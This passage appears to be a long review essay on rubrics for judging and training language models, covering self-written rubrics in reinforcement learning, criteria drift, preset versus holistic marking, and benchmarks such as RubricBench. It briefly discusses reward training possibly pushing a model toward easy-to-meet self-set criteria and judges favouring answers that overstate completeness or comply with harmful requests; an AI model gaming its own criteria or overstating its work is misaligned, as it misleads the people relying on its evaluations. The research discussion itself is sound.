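In training, this output would have scored 1 on the model's own rubric, but only 0.2 on the format term, because the rubric had six criteria. If the answer also met every criterion in the reference rubric, the total would be 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.04 = 0.84. If the model had written the same words in lower case, it would have broken one of four hard rules, and the score on its own rubric would have fallen to 8/10. If the reference score had fallen equally, the total would have been 0.68. Using capitals would therefore have added 0.16 to the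 total, the same amount as writing four more criteria and meeting them all.

The free-thinking model also listed the requirements and even checked its answer against them, so having a list was not enough. Training had rewarded the Think-with-Rubrics model for meeting the criteria it wrote, while the free-thinking model had never lost reward for ignoring its list.

The example also shows that a rubric may add little to the request. "Capitalise all your words" could mean capital letters throughout or just at the start of each word, and the model's rule that all words must be capitalised doesn't specify which. None of the criteria covered the quality of the advice, which is bland.

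### How much the rubrics helped

Yu and colleagues used three tests of instruction following. IFEval and IFBench contain requests with conditions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and an answer passes only if it meets every condition. InfoBench breaks broader instructions into separate questions about the answer.

The model trained with the mixed reward averaged 57.9 on the three tests. The best baseline, which could think freely and earned reward only for meeting reference rubrics, averaged 54.0. The baselines went through the same two stages of training, so the comparison is reasonably fair. A model that wrote rubrics but earned reward only for meeting the reference ones averaged 56.8. So about 2.8 points of the 3.9-point gain came from writing a rubric first, and the other 1.1 from adding reward for following it.

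The model rewarded for meeting its own rubric rather than the reference one scored slightly higher, at 57.2. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that models could improve without human criteria. But even this model had outside help, since it had learned to write rubrics from Gemini's examples, and the verifier that scored it had learned from the dataset that the reference rubrics came from.

The gains also varied between tests. With rubrics, the model scored 65.6 on IFEval, compared with 59.7 for the free-thinking baseline. On IFBench, the scores were 24.8 and 22.1. But the free-thinking baseline had also scored 24.8 on IFBench after the warm-up, then got worse during reinforcement learning, so writing rubrics mostly avoided a loss on that test. IFBench has only about 300 requests, so the 2.7-point difference amounts to about eight of them.

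Rubrics averaged 231 tokens (pieces of words), compared with 401 for free thinking. But they still made the model slower than one that answered directly, which Yu and colleagues list as a drawback.

A 4-billion-parameter version showed a similar pattern on IFEval and IFBench. It averaged 43.2 when trained only on its own rubrics and 41.5 with the mixed reward, compared with 39.1 for the best baseline. Yu and colleagues suggest that smaller models gain more from a reward for following their own criteria because they have more trouble sticking to them.

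They measured this in the larger model by having the verifier score each answer on the rubric the model had just written. After the warm-up, the average score was 58.9 on IFEval and 60.2 on IFBench, so the answers failed to meet a large part of the model's own rubric. The mixed reward raised these scores to 69.4 and 77.8. Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the reward for following its own rubric, but rewarding the model on reference rubrics alone raised the scores to 68.7 and 75.1. Most of the improvement therefore came without any direct reward for consistency, perhaps because the model's rubric and the reference rubric overlapped so much that following one usually meant following the other.

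### Poor standards for judging other answers

The most awkward result for this approach came when the researchers used the model's rubrics to judge other answers. They gave each version's rubrics to the same judge, Qwen3-8B, and measured how often it picked the right answer on RewardBench 2, a set of comparisons in five categories. The table compares the judge's accuracy with each version's own performance on the instruction-following tests.

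| Version of the 8B model | Average on the three instruction tests | Accuracy of a judge using its rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.2 | 71.3% |
| After the warm-up | 53.2 | 71.7% |
| Reward for the reference rubric only | 56.8 | 74.6% |
| Reward for its own rubric only | 57.2 | 68.1% |
| Mixed reward | 57.9 | 73.6% |

Training the model on its own rubrics improved its answers by 11 points over the untrained model, but made its rubrics worse guides for a judge. Training on reference rubrics improved both the answers and the rubrics. Compared with the warm-up, the model trained only on its own rubrics lost 7 to 8 points each in factual accuracy, safety, and keeping to the subject, while its mathematics rubrics improved by about 4 points.

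Yu and colleagues conclude that these rubrics are cues for the model's own writing rather than general standards of quality. A cook who oversalted a dish can use the note "less salt" next time, but a competition judge cannot use it to assess other cooks' dishes. Similarly, a criterion can help the model avoid its usual mistake without describing what generally separates good answers from bad ones.

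A less flattering explanation is that rewarding a model for meeting its own criteria could push it towards criteria that are easy to meet. Such criteria don't harm a writer, but they are useless to a judge because nearly every answer meets them. Both explanations predict the results in the table, so the experiment can't distinguish them. It also didn't test the judge without a rubric, so it shows which rubrics were better but not whether any of them helped.

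This study supports the guidance argument more than the commitment argument. An AI writing a magazine article needs only criteria that improve its own draft, but an AI choosing among forty pupils' essays needs criteria that distinguish better essays from worse ones. In this experiment, the model's criteria became better at distinguishing other people's work only when its training included reference rubrics. Whether today's much stronger models write the criteria that people would write is a separate question.

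### Larger models and open-ended tasks

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only instruction following, where success is fairly easy to define. Most conditions in IFEval are stated in the request, so the model mainly has to copy them out and follow them. The teacher's request for "the best three" essays states almost no conditions. An AI would have to work out for itself that the essays should cover different subjects, and if it left this out of its rubric, using the rubric would draw its attention to other criteria instead.

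Later studies have moved towards open-ended questions, but they have also changed the method. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reward Supervision*, trained Qwen3-8B on science questions using two copies of the model, a teacher that saw a rubric and a student that saw only the question. The student wrote an answer, and training moved its choice at each step closer to what the teacher would have written there. The student averaged 70.6 on six tests, compared with 69.7 for the best alternative and 69.6 for a model rewarded according to rubric scores. On one of the open-ended tests, the model rewarded this way beat the student by 69.9 to 68.6. These differences are small, and the method is interesting mainly because the student never writes a rubric when it answers. This suggests that a model can absorb some of a rubric's guidance in training and answer without writing one first.

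*Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) also shows the model rubrics only during training. It uses medical and scientific questions and models of up to 14 billion parameters. Rubrics were more useful than reference answers, because a good rubric describes the whole range of good answers and a reference answer is only one of them. The researchers warn that this may not hold for poor or machine-written rubrics, which could teach the model to meet criteria that nobody wanted. They did not test the method on long creative writing.

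*EvoRubrics* (2026) stays closer to the original idea, since a trained rubric writer supplies criteria that the answering model reads before it replies to a medical question. But the instructions say the criteria may be incomplete or wrong, and tell the model to draft its normal answer first and then skim them as an optional check. This reduces both the guidance the model gets from the criteria and the harm a bad list can do, which seems sensible when a wrong criterion could affect someone's treatment.

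*GenRubric* (2026) addresses the problem of private cues. It trains a model to write rubrics and rates each one by whether answers written to satisfy it also do well on other rubrics for the same question. A cue that only its writer can use should do badly. Rubrics from the trained models, which had 4 to 14 billion parameters, agreed with experts' rubrics more closely than rubrics from general-purpose models did. The method still relies on agreement between rubrics, so it would miss a requirement that all of them leave out.

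Researchers have also begun to test rubrics written by much larger models. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) compares three rubric writers, including Anthropic's Opus 5, on 105 health questions from HealthBench. A different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, writes the answers, so the study concerns how well large models write criteria for other models. Testing the guidance argument at that scale would require the same large model to answer with and without first writing a rubric. Creative writing would be a demanding test, because a request for a good short story gives the model few conditions to copy into its rubric.

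## The view that standards emerge from the work

Most readers can pick the better of two short stories, and many can then point to a passage and explain their choice, but few could have written that reason down beforehand. People who think standards emerge from the work consider this normal when judging anything complicated, because a list of criteria written before the work exists includes only what its author happened to think of.

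Much of what a teacher knows about essays comes to mind only when she reads an essay it applies to. She wouldn't list "doesn't explain the joke" as a criterion until a pupil explained a joke. Reading can also change what she wants. For example, a run of funny essays can make her care about humour. Criteria fixed in advance would then hold her to her old preferences, and asking her more questions beforehand wouldn't have helped, because she hadn't formed the new preference yet.

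### Grading needs criteria, and criteria need grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) coined the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* after watching people use their tool, EvalGen. It helps developers who run one prompt on hundreds of inputs and need to check the outputs automatically. GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. For each criterion, GPT-4 writes several candidate checks, each either a short program or an instruction to a judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the candidate that agrees best with those marks.

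The measure of agreement combines two rates. Coverage, *C*, is the share of bad outputs that the checks reject, and the false failure rate, *F*, is the share of good outputs that they reject by mistake:

alignment = 2 × *C* × (1 − *F*) ÷ (*C* + 1 − *F*)

A check that rejects everything has perfect coverage but an alignment of zero. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's checks caught 73% of the bad ones and wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones, for an alignment of 66%. SPADE, an earlier system that chooses criteria without human input, wrongly rejected the same share of good descriptions but caught only 49% of the bad ones, for an alignment of 54%. It also needed nine checks, while EvalGen needed four. On a second task, with medical transcripts, the two systems tied. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria and graded the outputs themselves, so the test favoured human input.

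Nine people who had built products with language models took part in the main study. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, was prompted to name up to three well-known entities in each of 100 tweets, describe each entity in a sentence, and leave out hashtags. Participants had up to 40 minutes to assemble a set of checks on its outputs. Two graded some outputs before choosing criteria, and the other seven began with criteria. Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised by how well GPT-4's suggestions matched what they wanted.

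The participants ran into trouble when they began grading, because they needed criteria to judge whether an output was good but discovered their criteria by judging outputs. Five of them hedged aloud as they graded, with remarks like "I guess".

Five participants changed their criteria in two ways. When they saw a new kind of bad output, they wanted to add a criterion for it, but EvalGen didn't allow this until they had finished and started again. They also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two people had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun and at first failed any output with an exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

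The rule about hashtags caused a subtler problem when some outputs dropped the symbol but kept the name, so that "#Nike" became "Nike". One participant had to work out whether that was acceptable and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Another didn't want Nike extracted at all, while a third wanted Nike without the symbol. The written criteria of these last two hadn't captured the difference, and EvalGen gave them both the same check, which looked for the hashtag character and so suited only the third participant.

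Grading first didn't end the drift, since the two people who did so kept refining their criteria afterwards. Another participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks, though they didn't believe it was bad, which shows a drawback of holding to a standard one no longer agrees with.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully set the criteria before people have judged outputs. They doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, and compare the situation to a court, where new cases keep testing the law. This is a strong conclusion to draw from nine people and one short session, in which only three participants went back to revise their checks. The study also didn't measure whether the later criteria were better. The participants who relaxed the rule on proper nouns may have realised that it had never mattered much, or they may have lowered their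 standard to what GPT-3.5 could do.

A larger study at IBM found that people sometimes revise their verdicts as well. Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *EvalAssist*, gave 15 practitioners six tasks each and recorded 131 evaluations. When a judge disagreed with them, participants might make a criterion more specific or more general, change their own judgment, or switch to a different judge. They liked scoring outputs one at a time when they wanted clarity and control, and preferred comparing pairs when the quality being judged was subjective. This fits the view that standards emerge, because someone can choose between two outputs without first saying how good an output must be. Ashktorab and colleagues also saw a risk that criteria would become too specific to the outputs people were looking at, and recommended showing them more varied examples.

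### Sadler's case against preset criteria

University teachers argued about this long before language models. Bloxham reports that explicit marking criteria had become so widely accepted as good practice that some universities made them compulsory. Universities hoped that breaking an overall judgment into parts would make marking more transparent to students and grades more objective.

In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, Sadler (2009) argued that the overall judgment of a piece of work is not the sum of judgments on separate criteria. He identified six anomalies in how assessors grade, and concluded that explicit grading models have a weaker theoretical foundation than people suppose. In notes for a keynote talk, he contrasts analytic marking, which applies several criteria specified in advance, with holistic marking, which starts with a judgment of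 the whole piece and then gives reasons for it.

Under the teacher's rubric for the school magazine, an original essay of the right length scores 4 out of 6 even if its prose is muddled. But if the prose is so muddled that readers can't find the idea, its originality is worth nothing to them. The teacher could add a rule for that case. With three criteria, there are three pairs that might interact like this, but with ten there are 45, and some interactions involve more than two criteria. A teacher who reads the whole essay accounts for these interactions without needing a rule.

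This objection differs from criteria drift. The developers in the EvalGen study changed their criteria as they saw more outputs, whereas Sadler's argument would apply even to a marker whose criteria never changed. The objection also poses a greater problem for rubrics used in training, where a program has to turn the criteria into a number.

His positive proposal is only that holistic appraisal deserves more investigation, which does not show that it is fairer. A marker who gives the grade first can choose reasons to suit it, which committing to criteria beforehand should prevent.

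### Learning or overfitting

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, compared the criteria people write before and after seeing any work. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten lay people who had used a dietitian or had help with their studies. For each of three requests, such as one for advice on breakfast cereal or a hint for an algebra problem, they read the request and spent about ten minutes writing criteria. They then read three models' answers and spent about 15 minutes revising the list or adding to it. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, went through the same two steps.

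The experts could say a great deal before reading any answers. One dietitian wanted any recommended cereal to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and for protein. Reading the answers mostly drew their attention to presentation. Before reading them, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was understandable, but afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2 each. They also reacted to mistakes. One added a criterion ruling out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended both.

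The models didn't do this. Their later criteria mostly described what the answers already contained and didn't rule out the dubious diets. After reading a solution to an equation, one model added the criterion that a response should identify multiplying both sides by 4 as the next step. The lists also became more alike after everyone had read the same answers. Experts and models that hadn't mentioned layout added criteria for clear structure after seeing it in the answers.

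Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask whether they were seeing real drift or something closer to overfitting, the machine learning term for fitting training examples so closely that performance on new ones suffers. For example, "Multiply both sides by 4" is a good criterion for almost no equation except the one it was written for. The researchers leave the question open, and they didn't test which criteria led to better scores.

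Some of the evidence that attention narrows is weak. The dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about asking the user follow-up questions before they saw the answers, and 0.6 afterwards. But the second figure counts only criteria they added or revised, and a dietitian who had already covered the point had no reason to write it again.

A direct test would use new examples. Suppose the teacher revises her criteria after ten essays. If she has learned something, the revised list should predict her verdicts on the other thirty better than the original did. The dietitian's ban on carb cycling would probably pass this test, because it states a professional opinion the dietitian already held before the answer brought it to mind. The relaxed rule on proper nouns might fail as soon as the developer switched to a better model.

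The researchers recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any output and then, if there is money for it, return to look for errors and omissions. They say models should write criteria only beforehand. Nobody has yet tried this workflow.

### When a judge should see the answers

Designers of automated judges face the same choice. Someone who writes a rubric from the request alone can't tailor it to favour one answer, but the rubric may be generic. Criteria such as clarity, relevance and politeness can't separate two answers that meet them all.

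A writer who has read the answers knows where they differ, but may mistake features they share for requirements and miss whatever they all leave out. If no candidate plan for an elderly group's walking tour includes a rest break, comparing the plans won't reveal the need for one.

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested a middle course, in which the rubric writer reads eight sample answers to the same request but not the two answers being judged. The two tests were JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers to hard questions, many in mathematics and coding, and PPE, which has about 10,200 pairs that people had compared in ordinary chats. The table shows how often two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, picked the right answer. The last column shows results for the researchers' own method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition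 (RRD).

| Judge and test | No rubric | Rubric from the request alone | Rubric after sample answers | RRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 55.6% | 42.9% | 66.8% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o, PPE | 67.1% | 55.2% | 64.7% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1, JudgeBench | 57.4% | 41.5% | 56.0% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.1, PPE | 66.9% | 56.7% | 65.9% | 70.9% |

Rubrics written from the request alone made both judges worse on both tests, by 10 to 16 percentage points. Writing the rubrics after reading sample answers recovered most of the loss or more, but the judge did better than with no rubric in only one case out of four. These results support reading some answers before writing criteria, but also the more radical idea of using no rubric.

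RRD beat both. It starts with criteria based on the eight samples and splits any criterion that more than two samples meet, since it separates too few answers. "Has a good opening" might become "opens with a specific event" and "introduces the narrator within two sentences". It then discards criteria that duplicate others or that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's. Finally, it adjusts the weights so that criteria that tend to agree don't count as independent evidence.

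The filter brings in an outside standard because it is based on the assumption that the stronger model's answers are better. The samples were also similar to the answers being judged, since GPT-4o wrote half of the samples and every answer in the JudgeBench pairs. A rubric based on these samples might work less well on answers from a very different writer.

### A draft first, then criteria

Criteria tailored to a piece of work help when the aim is to improve it. In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read a question and a draft answer and write a rubric for that answer. A second model takes one criterion at a time, scores the draft, explains the score, suggests a specific change and rewrites the answer.

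Human raters compared these rubrics with a fixed list of nine general criteria on 240 answers. On a five-point scale, the tailored rubrics scored 3.97 for relevance and 4.24 for coverage, while the fixed list scored 3.33 and 4.03. Tailored criteria are, unsurprisingly, more relevant than a general list. The raters didn't compare the tailored rubrics with criteria written from the question alone, which would have shown what reading the draft added.

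GPT-5 rated 73% of the revised answers as better on the criterion in question, 20% as unchanged and 7% as worse. The model the researchers started with already improved 69% of answers before their training, when given the same criteria. Because GPT-5 checked one criterion at a time, an answer could count as improved even if the revision made it worse in another way.

The method works better for drafting than for choosing. If the teacher's AI wrote a new rubric for each of the forty essays, one essay might score 80% on criteria about humour and another 75% on criteria about structure, and the scores wouldn't show which essay was better.

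### Rubrics that users revise as they go

In *iRULER*, Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) built a tool that lets people write a rubric, apply it to a piece of writing and then revise the rubric. GPT-4.1 scores the writing on each criterion. The user can ask why it gave that score, why it didn't give a higher one, and how the text would have to change to earn one. The tool gives the same kind of feedback on the rubric itself, using a "rubric of rubrics" that covers how well the criteria fit the task, how clearly the levels differ and how descriptive the wording is.

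The researchers tested the two halves separately. In the first experiment, 48 people revised essays that initially scored about 60 out of 100. The rubric was fixed, so this experiment tested the explanations rather than changes to the criteria. Essays gained 30.8 points with iRULER, 23.8 with a read-only rubric, and 16.2 with general comments. The difference between iRULER and the read-only rubric wasn't statistically significant on this score, but it was when the judge scored without a rubric.

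In the second experiment, 36 people wrote rubrics from scratch. Rubrics written with iRULER scored 86.3, compared with 79.7 and 78.4 for the other two groups. The scoring used the same rubric of rubrics that had guided the feedback, so the scores partly measured how well people had followed that feedback. Two writing tutors' grades for essays agreed closely with the model's overall scores, but nobody checked the rubric scores in a similar way.

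Only six people used the whole loop, and there was no comparison group. They went back to revise their rubrics an average of 1.9 times. Rubric scores rose by 7.5 points and writing scores by 10.5. One participant noticed that a criterion for organisation also measured grammar, and narrowed it to structure. This was a useful case of criteria drift, since the person had always meant structure but needed to see the criterion in use to find the fault. Another participant found it overwhelming to judge the essay and the rubric at once.

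Revising criteria also creates work that hardly shows up in these short sessions. If the teacher adds humour to her criteria after the tenth essay, she has to reread the first ten to be fair. An AI can rescore them in seconds, but only if it has kept the essays and knows that the standard has changed.

### Criteria from an expert's comments

An expert who has commented on many drafts has left evidence of a standard, even if they have never written it down. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) tried to recover that standard from comments on particular passages.

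A model first reads the comments and proposes a rubric describing when a reviewer would object and to what. Another model uses the rubric to predict the comment on each marked passage, and a judge scores from 0 to 10 how well the prediction matches the real comment. The predicting model records which criteria led to each prediction, so when a prediction is wrong, the system can rewrite the criterion responsible, or add a new one if the rubric didn't cover the reviewer's concern. After ten rounds, the researchers kept the version that did best on a separate set of documents and tested it on documents that had not been used before. This addresses the worry about overfitting, because a rubric that merely described the old drafts would not help predict comments on new ones.

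Across nine tasks, the average score rose from 2.90 without a rubric to 4.66 with the first rubric and 4.93 after refinement, so most of the gain came from first writing the criteria down. Looking up three similar past comments and giving them to the model produced a score of 3.97.

Only two of the tasks used real comments, and their gains were small. For essays by language learners, the score rose from 7.98 to 8.71. For research proposals, all reviewed by one person, it rose from 3.00 to 3.42, a gain within the variation between runs. In the other seven tasks, a model had written the comments from an existing rubric, so there was a clear list of criteria to recover, which a real reviewer may not have.

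The refined rubric for research proposals grew from five items to nine. The additions include the things this reviewer tends to praise and literature reviews that list papers without comparing them. The reviewer could correct such a list in a few minutes. But the researchers told the model which passages had attracted comments, so the scores don't show whether it could choose which passages to comment on. The method also needs a stock of past comments, which a teacher may have after years of marking but someone making a request for the first time does not.

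## Whether models write the criteria people would write

To write a useful rubric from a request alone, a model has to work out what the person would care about. RubricBench (Zhang et al., March 2026) measures how well models do this. The same judge picks the better of two answers with no rubric, with its own rubric and with one that experts wrote. Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the answer people had preferred in 57.3% of pairs without a rubric, 60.4% with its own and 82.5% with the experts'. It judged about 250 more of the 1,147 pairs correctly with the experts' rubric than with its own.

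### One judge, three rubrics

The pairs came from existing collections that cover chat, coding, science, safety and instruction following. Zhang and colleagues kept a pair only if it was difficult in at least one of three ways. Some requests combined several conditions, including unstated ones, such as avoiding jargon when explaining blockchain to grandparents. In some pairs, the worse answer looked better because it was at least 1.5 times as long, more neatly formatted or more confident. In some, mistakes in the reasoning were hidden behind a plausible conclusion.

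Nine annotators worked on the rubrics. For each request, two people independently wrote criteria, and a senior reviewer merged their lists and kept only the criteria both writers agreed on. Most finished rubrics had four to six yes-or-no checks.

| Judge | Experts' rubric | Its own rubric | Gap between the two rubrics | No rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 82.9% | 54.6% | 28.3 points | 51.5% |
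| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.7% | 56.4% | 28.3 | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.3% | 58.0% | 27.3 | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.9% | 57.8% | 27.1 | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.4% | 46.7% | 26.7 | 40.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.2% | 59.3% | 24.9 | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5% | 60.4% | 22.1 | 57.3% |

A judge that guessed would score about 50%. Two judges scored lower than that without a rubric, which is possible because the filter favoured pairs with a misleadingly polished answer. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 19 points from writing a rubric, but the five judges that started above 50% gained only 2 to 4 points.

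The judges might have been bad at applying their own criteria. To check, the researchers had two people judge 100 of the pairs. The people were right 92% of the time with the experts' rubrics and 61% with rubrics that Gemini had written. Gemini scored 83% and 54% on the same pairs, so using its rubrics instead of the experts' lowered accuracy about as much for people as for the model. Nobody judged these pairs without a rubric, so it isn't clear whether Gemini's criteria misled people or just didn't help them.

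### What the generated lists contained

Zhang and colleagues also compared the lists themselves. They used five published methods for prompting a model to write a rubric, and calculated two shares:

recall = experts' criteria that the model also wrote ÷ all the experts' criteria

unmatched share = model's criteria that match none of the experts' ÷ all the model's criteria

The methods found between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the criteria they wrote matched none of the experts'. OpenRubric wrote about 15 criteria per request. For an expert list of five, it would on average find two or three and add about eleven others. CheckEval, which found the largest share of the experts' criteria, starts from general criteria that people have chosen.

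Two criteria matched only if they would accept and reject essentially the same answers, so a vaguer version of an expert's criterion counted as a miss. If the teacher wants the three essays to cover different subjects and the model writes that the selection should be varied, the model's recall falls and it also has an unmatched criterion, although a judge might apply the two criteria in the same way. A second model did the matching, and people agreed with it on 79% of a sample.

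The researchers call unmatched criteria hallucinations, which seems too harsh. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how necessary each criterion was to the request, and it put 18% of the models' criteria and 10% of the experts' in the lowest category, for irrelevant or invented requirements. Most of the unmatched criteria were probably reasonable. But they can still mislead a judge that counts criteria. If the worse answer alone meets three criteria about polish and the better answer alone meets two about substance, the judge will pick the worse one.

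More computation didn't help. When GPT-4o-mini went from 4 sampled rubrics per request to 32, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57%. When Gemini revised its rubric twice, its accuracy went from 58.0% to 58.6% and then to 58.2%. Accuracy reached 75.4% with two criteria drawn at random from the experts' list, and 85.3% with eight. The models repeatedly missed the criteria that mattered, and the extra rubrics mostly missed them too.

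### A question with no interest rate

One request in RubricBench reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". It leaves out the interest rate and whether the 120,000 is a single deposit. A single deposit of that size would grow to about 291,000 in 30 years at 3% a year, and to about 519,000 at 5%.

The experts' rubric had three checks: the answer should point out that key variables are missing, avoid a specific calculation based on guesses, and ask for the missing information. One answer asked for the rate and passed. The other assumed 3%, calculated the savings and failed. The model's rubric checked whether the arithmetic was right under the answer's own assumptions, so the answer that asked for the rate failed because it contained no number, and the one that assumed 3% passed.

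A model that used this rubric to guide its own work would learn not to ask. But the experts' rubric is also debatable. An answer such as "at 3% you would have about 291,000, but tell me your actual rate" would fail its check against calculating from guesses, yet many people would find it the most useful reply. OpenAI's guidance for ordinary conversation favours stating assumptions this way.

In another case, the user asked for Java code to convert any SQL query into a query for MongoDB, a database that works differently, and wanted it to "handle all the cases". The experts' rubric required the answer to say that this was unrealistic, list the queries it would support, and provide code for those. The model's rubric made "all the cases" a requirement and added its own requirements for a particular software library and code structure. A judge using the model's rubric accepted an answer that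 presented a partial converter as complete and rejected one that was honest about its limited scope.

The same reversal occurred with safety requests. When someone asks for something a model should refuse, a rubric that checks whether the answer did everything requested will favour the harmful answer. Accuracy on the safety pairs was between 25% and 29%, depending on the method, with rubrics that Gemini 3 Flash wrote, compared with around 90% with the experts' rubrics.

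### Correct criteria, wrong verdicts

Even with the experts' rubrics, the judges got at least 15% of pairs wrong. Zhang and colleagues looked at the reasoning behind some of these verdicts and found four recurring mistakes.

Judges sometimes excused a missing essential requirement because an answer offered a pleasant extra. One rubric required complete replacement code. The judge noted that the second answer didn't provide it, but chose that answer for its better explanation. Judges also weighted criteria wrongly. In response to a request for a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback, one answer used an invented player and the other wasn't a screenplay. The judge chose between them by counting how many criteria each met.

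When two answers about drinking water both met every criterion, the judge made up another to break the tie. In a version of the SQL task, it chose an answer mainly because the code compiled, even though the part that should have converted the queries contained only comments.

Some of these mistakes come partly from the rubric. A plain checklist doesn't show which conditions are essential or how to break a tie, and the researchers suggest marking hard requirements or adding weights. Both kinds of error matter for an AI that writes criteria and then works alone, since it can leave out the right criterion or write it down and then judge against it.

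### How far the result extends

RubricBench contains only pairs that passed a filter for difficulty, so it doesn't show how large the gap is for everyday requests. Self-written rubrics also hurt judging on less selective tests, which suggests that the filter didn't just make them look worse than they are. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, judged pairs from three general benchmarks. It averaged 87.0% with no rubric and 78.5% with its own. Shen and colleagues had also found that rubrics written from the request alone made judges worse. When the better answer is fairly obvious, an overall impression is often enough, and a mediocre checklist can make the judgment worse.

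The other assumption is that the experts' criteria are the right ones, but experts don't all write the same list. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), human graders independently wrote rubrics for business cases. The rubrics had 10.7 criteria on average, and any two differed by an average of 3.6. Scores from an automated rubric and judge correlated at 0.54 with the human graders' scores, close to the agreement among the graders themselves. RubricBench avoids much of this variation by keeping only the criteria experts agreed on, but this also discards requirements that one careful expert noticed and another missed.

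Models do better on a looser comparison. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) introduced GER-Eval, which asks a model for criteria for a whole type of task instead of a single request. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, wrote criteria for judging dialogue, replies to instructions, news summaries and biomedical summaries. They usually proposed five to eight, and on average between 59% and 94% of the distinct ones matched a criterion that people had defined, depending on the model and prompt. These are general criteria such as coherence and fluency, which anyone judging a summary might list. They are much easier to guess than the condition that decides one particular case, which RubricBench asks for.

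Models and people can name the same criterion and still give different scores. When models in GER-Eval applied the human criteria, their scores correlated with people's at about 0.8 to 0.9 on dialogue and instructions, about 0.5 on news summaries, and below 0.3 on biomedical summaries. Models were fairly consistent when they reused their own criteria but agreed less with one another. Siro and colleagues conclude that each model has its own way of evaluating text. If so, a model that applies its own criteria consistently may be repeating its own interpretation.

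Agreement between models doesn't reliably indicate agreement with people either. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, took the criteria on which several judges disagreed most and had a model rewrite them more clearly. On one of three datasets, the judges then agreed more with one another, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. Clearer wording can make judges apply a criterion more consistently even when it's the wrong criterion.

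### Nine ways a rubric can go wrong

Missing criteria are one of nine kinds of rubric defect that Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, which draws on research about educational testing. The examples below show how each might appear in a rubric for the school magazine.

| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The essay is delightful" |
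| Ungrounded verification | "The account of the trip is true", when the judge has no record of the trip |
| Several conditions in one | "Original and within the page limit" |
| Missing criteria | Nothing about the three essays covering different subjects |
| Misalignment | "Uses the vocabulary on this term's exam" |
| Rigidity | "Opens with a line of dialogue" |
| Redundancy | "Easy to follow" and "clear to an outsider" as separate criteria |
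| Hackability | "Says that the idea is original" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Length counts for more than originality |

The SQL rubric had at least two of these defects, since it left out feasibility and was rigid about the library.

Experts make such mistakes too. Aich and colleagues examined 48 expert-written rubrics for professional and computing tasks and found that 10 gave more of the score to less essential requirements. However, GPT-5.5 decided which criteria were essential by playing five specialists for each task and voting, so the finding shows disagreement between experts and a model. A real panel might side with the experts. Still, it is easy to get weights wrong. In the teacher's rubric, the page limit has a weight of 1 out of 6, so an essay too long to print can score 5/6.

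Models are poor at spotting these defects by reading. The researchers deliberately damaged good rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the defect, if there was one. It was right 56.7% of the time and labelled only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A simple classifier named the defect in 75% of damaged rubrics, but it had the advantage of comparing measurements of each damaged rubric with those of the original. Asking a model to revise its own list won't reliably improve the list if the model misses real defects and reports ones that aren't there.

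### Learning criteria from people's choices

Sun and colleagues argue that models write weak rubrics because they describe a good answer, while judging requires criteria that separate two similar answers. Their method, SVR, learns more discriminating criteria from 36,591 requests, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

A model looks at each pair and proposes criteria that distinguish the two answers. These go into a shared bank, which ended up with about 1,000 criteria. For a new request, a small neural network estimates which of them are relevant, and the judge compares the answers on the top six. The result is a margin in favour of the first answer:

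margin = sum over the criteria of (relevance × weight × difference)

The difference is 1 if only answer A meets the criterion, −1 if only answer B does, and 0 if both or neither do. It goes up by 0.25 if the judge thinks A does better on that point, and down by 0.25 if the judge thinks B does. Suppose two criteria each have a relevance of 0.5. The first has a weight of 2, and only A meets it and does better on it. The second has a weight of 1, and both answers meet it, but B does better. The margin is 0.5 × 2 × 1.25 − 0.5 × 1 × 0.25 = 1.125, so A wins.

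Training adjusts the relevance estimates and weights so that preferred answers rank higher. It then focuses on pairs the system gets wrong or only narrowly right. For each pair, a model writes a new, plausible answer that is worse than the preferred one, and the system looks for criteria that distinguish the two. The name comes from support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends on the cases closest to it.

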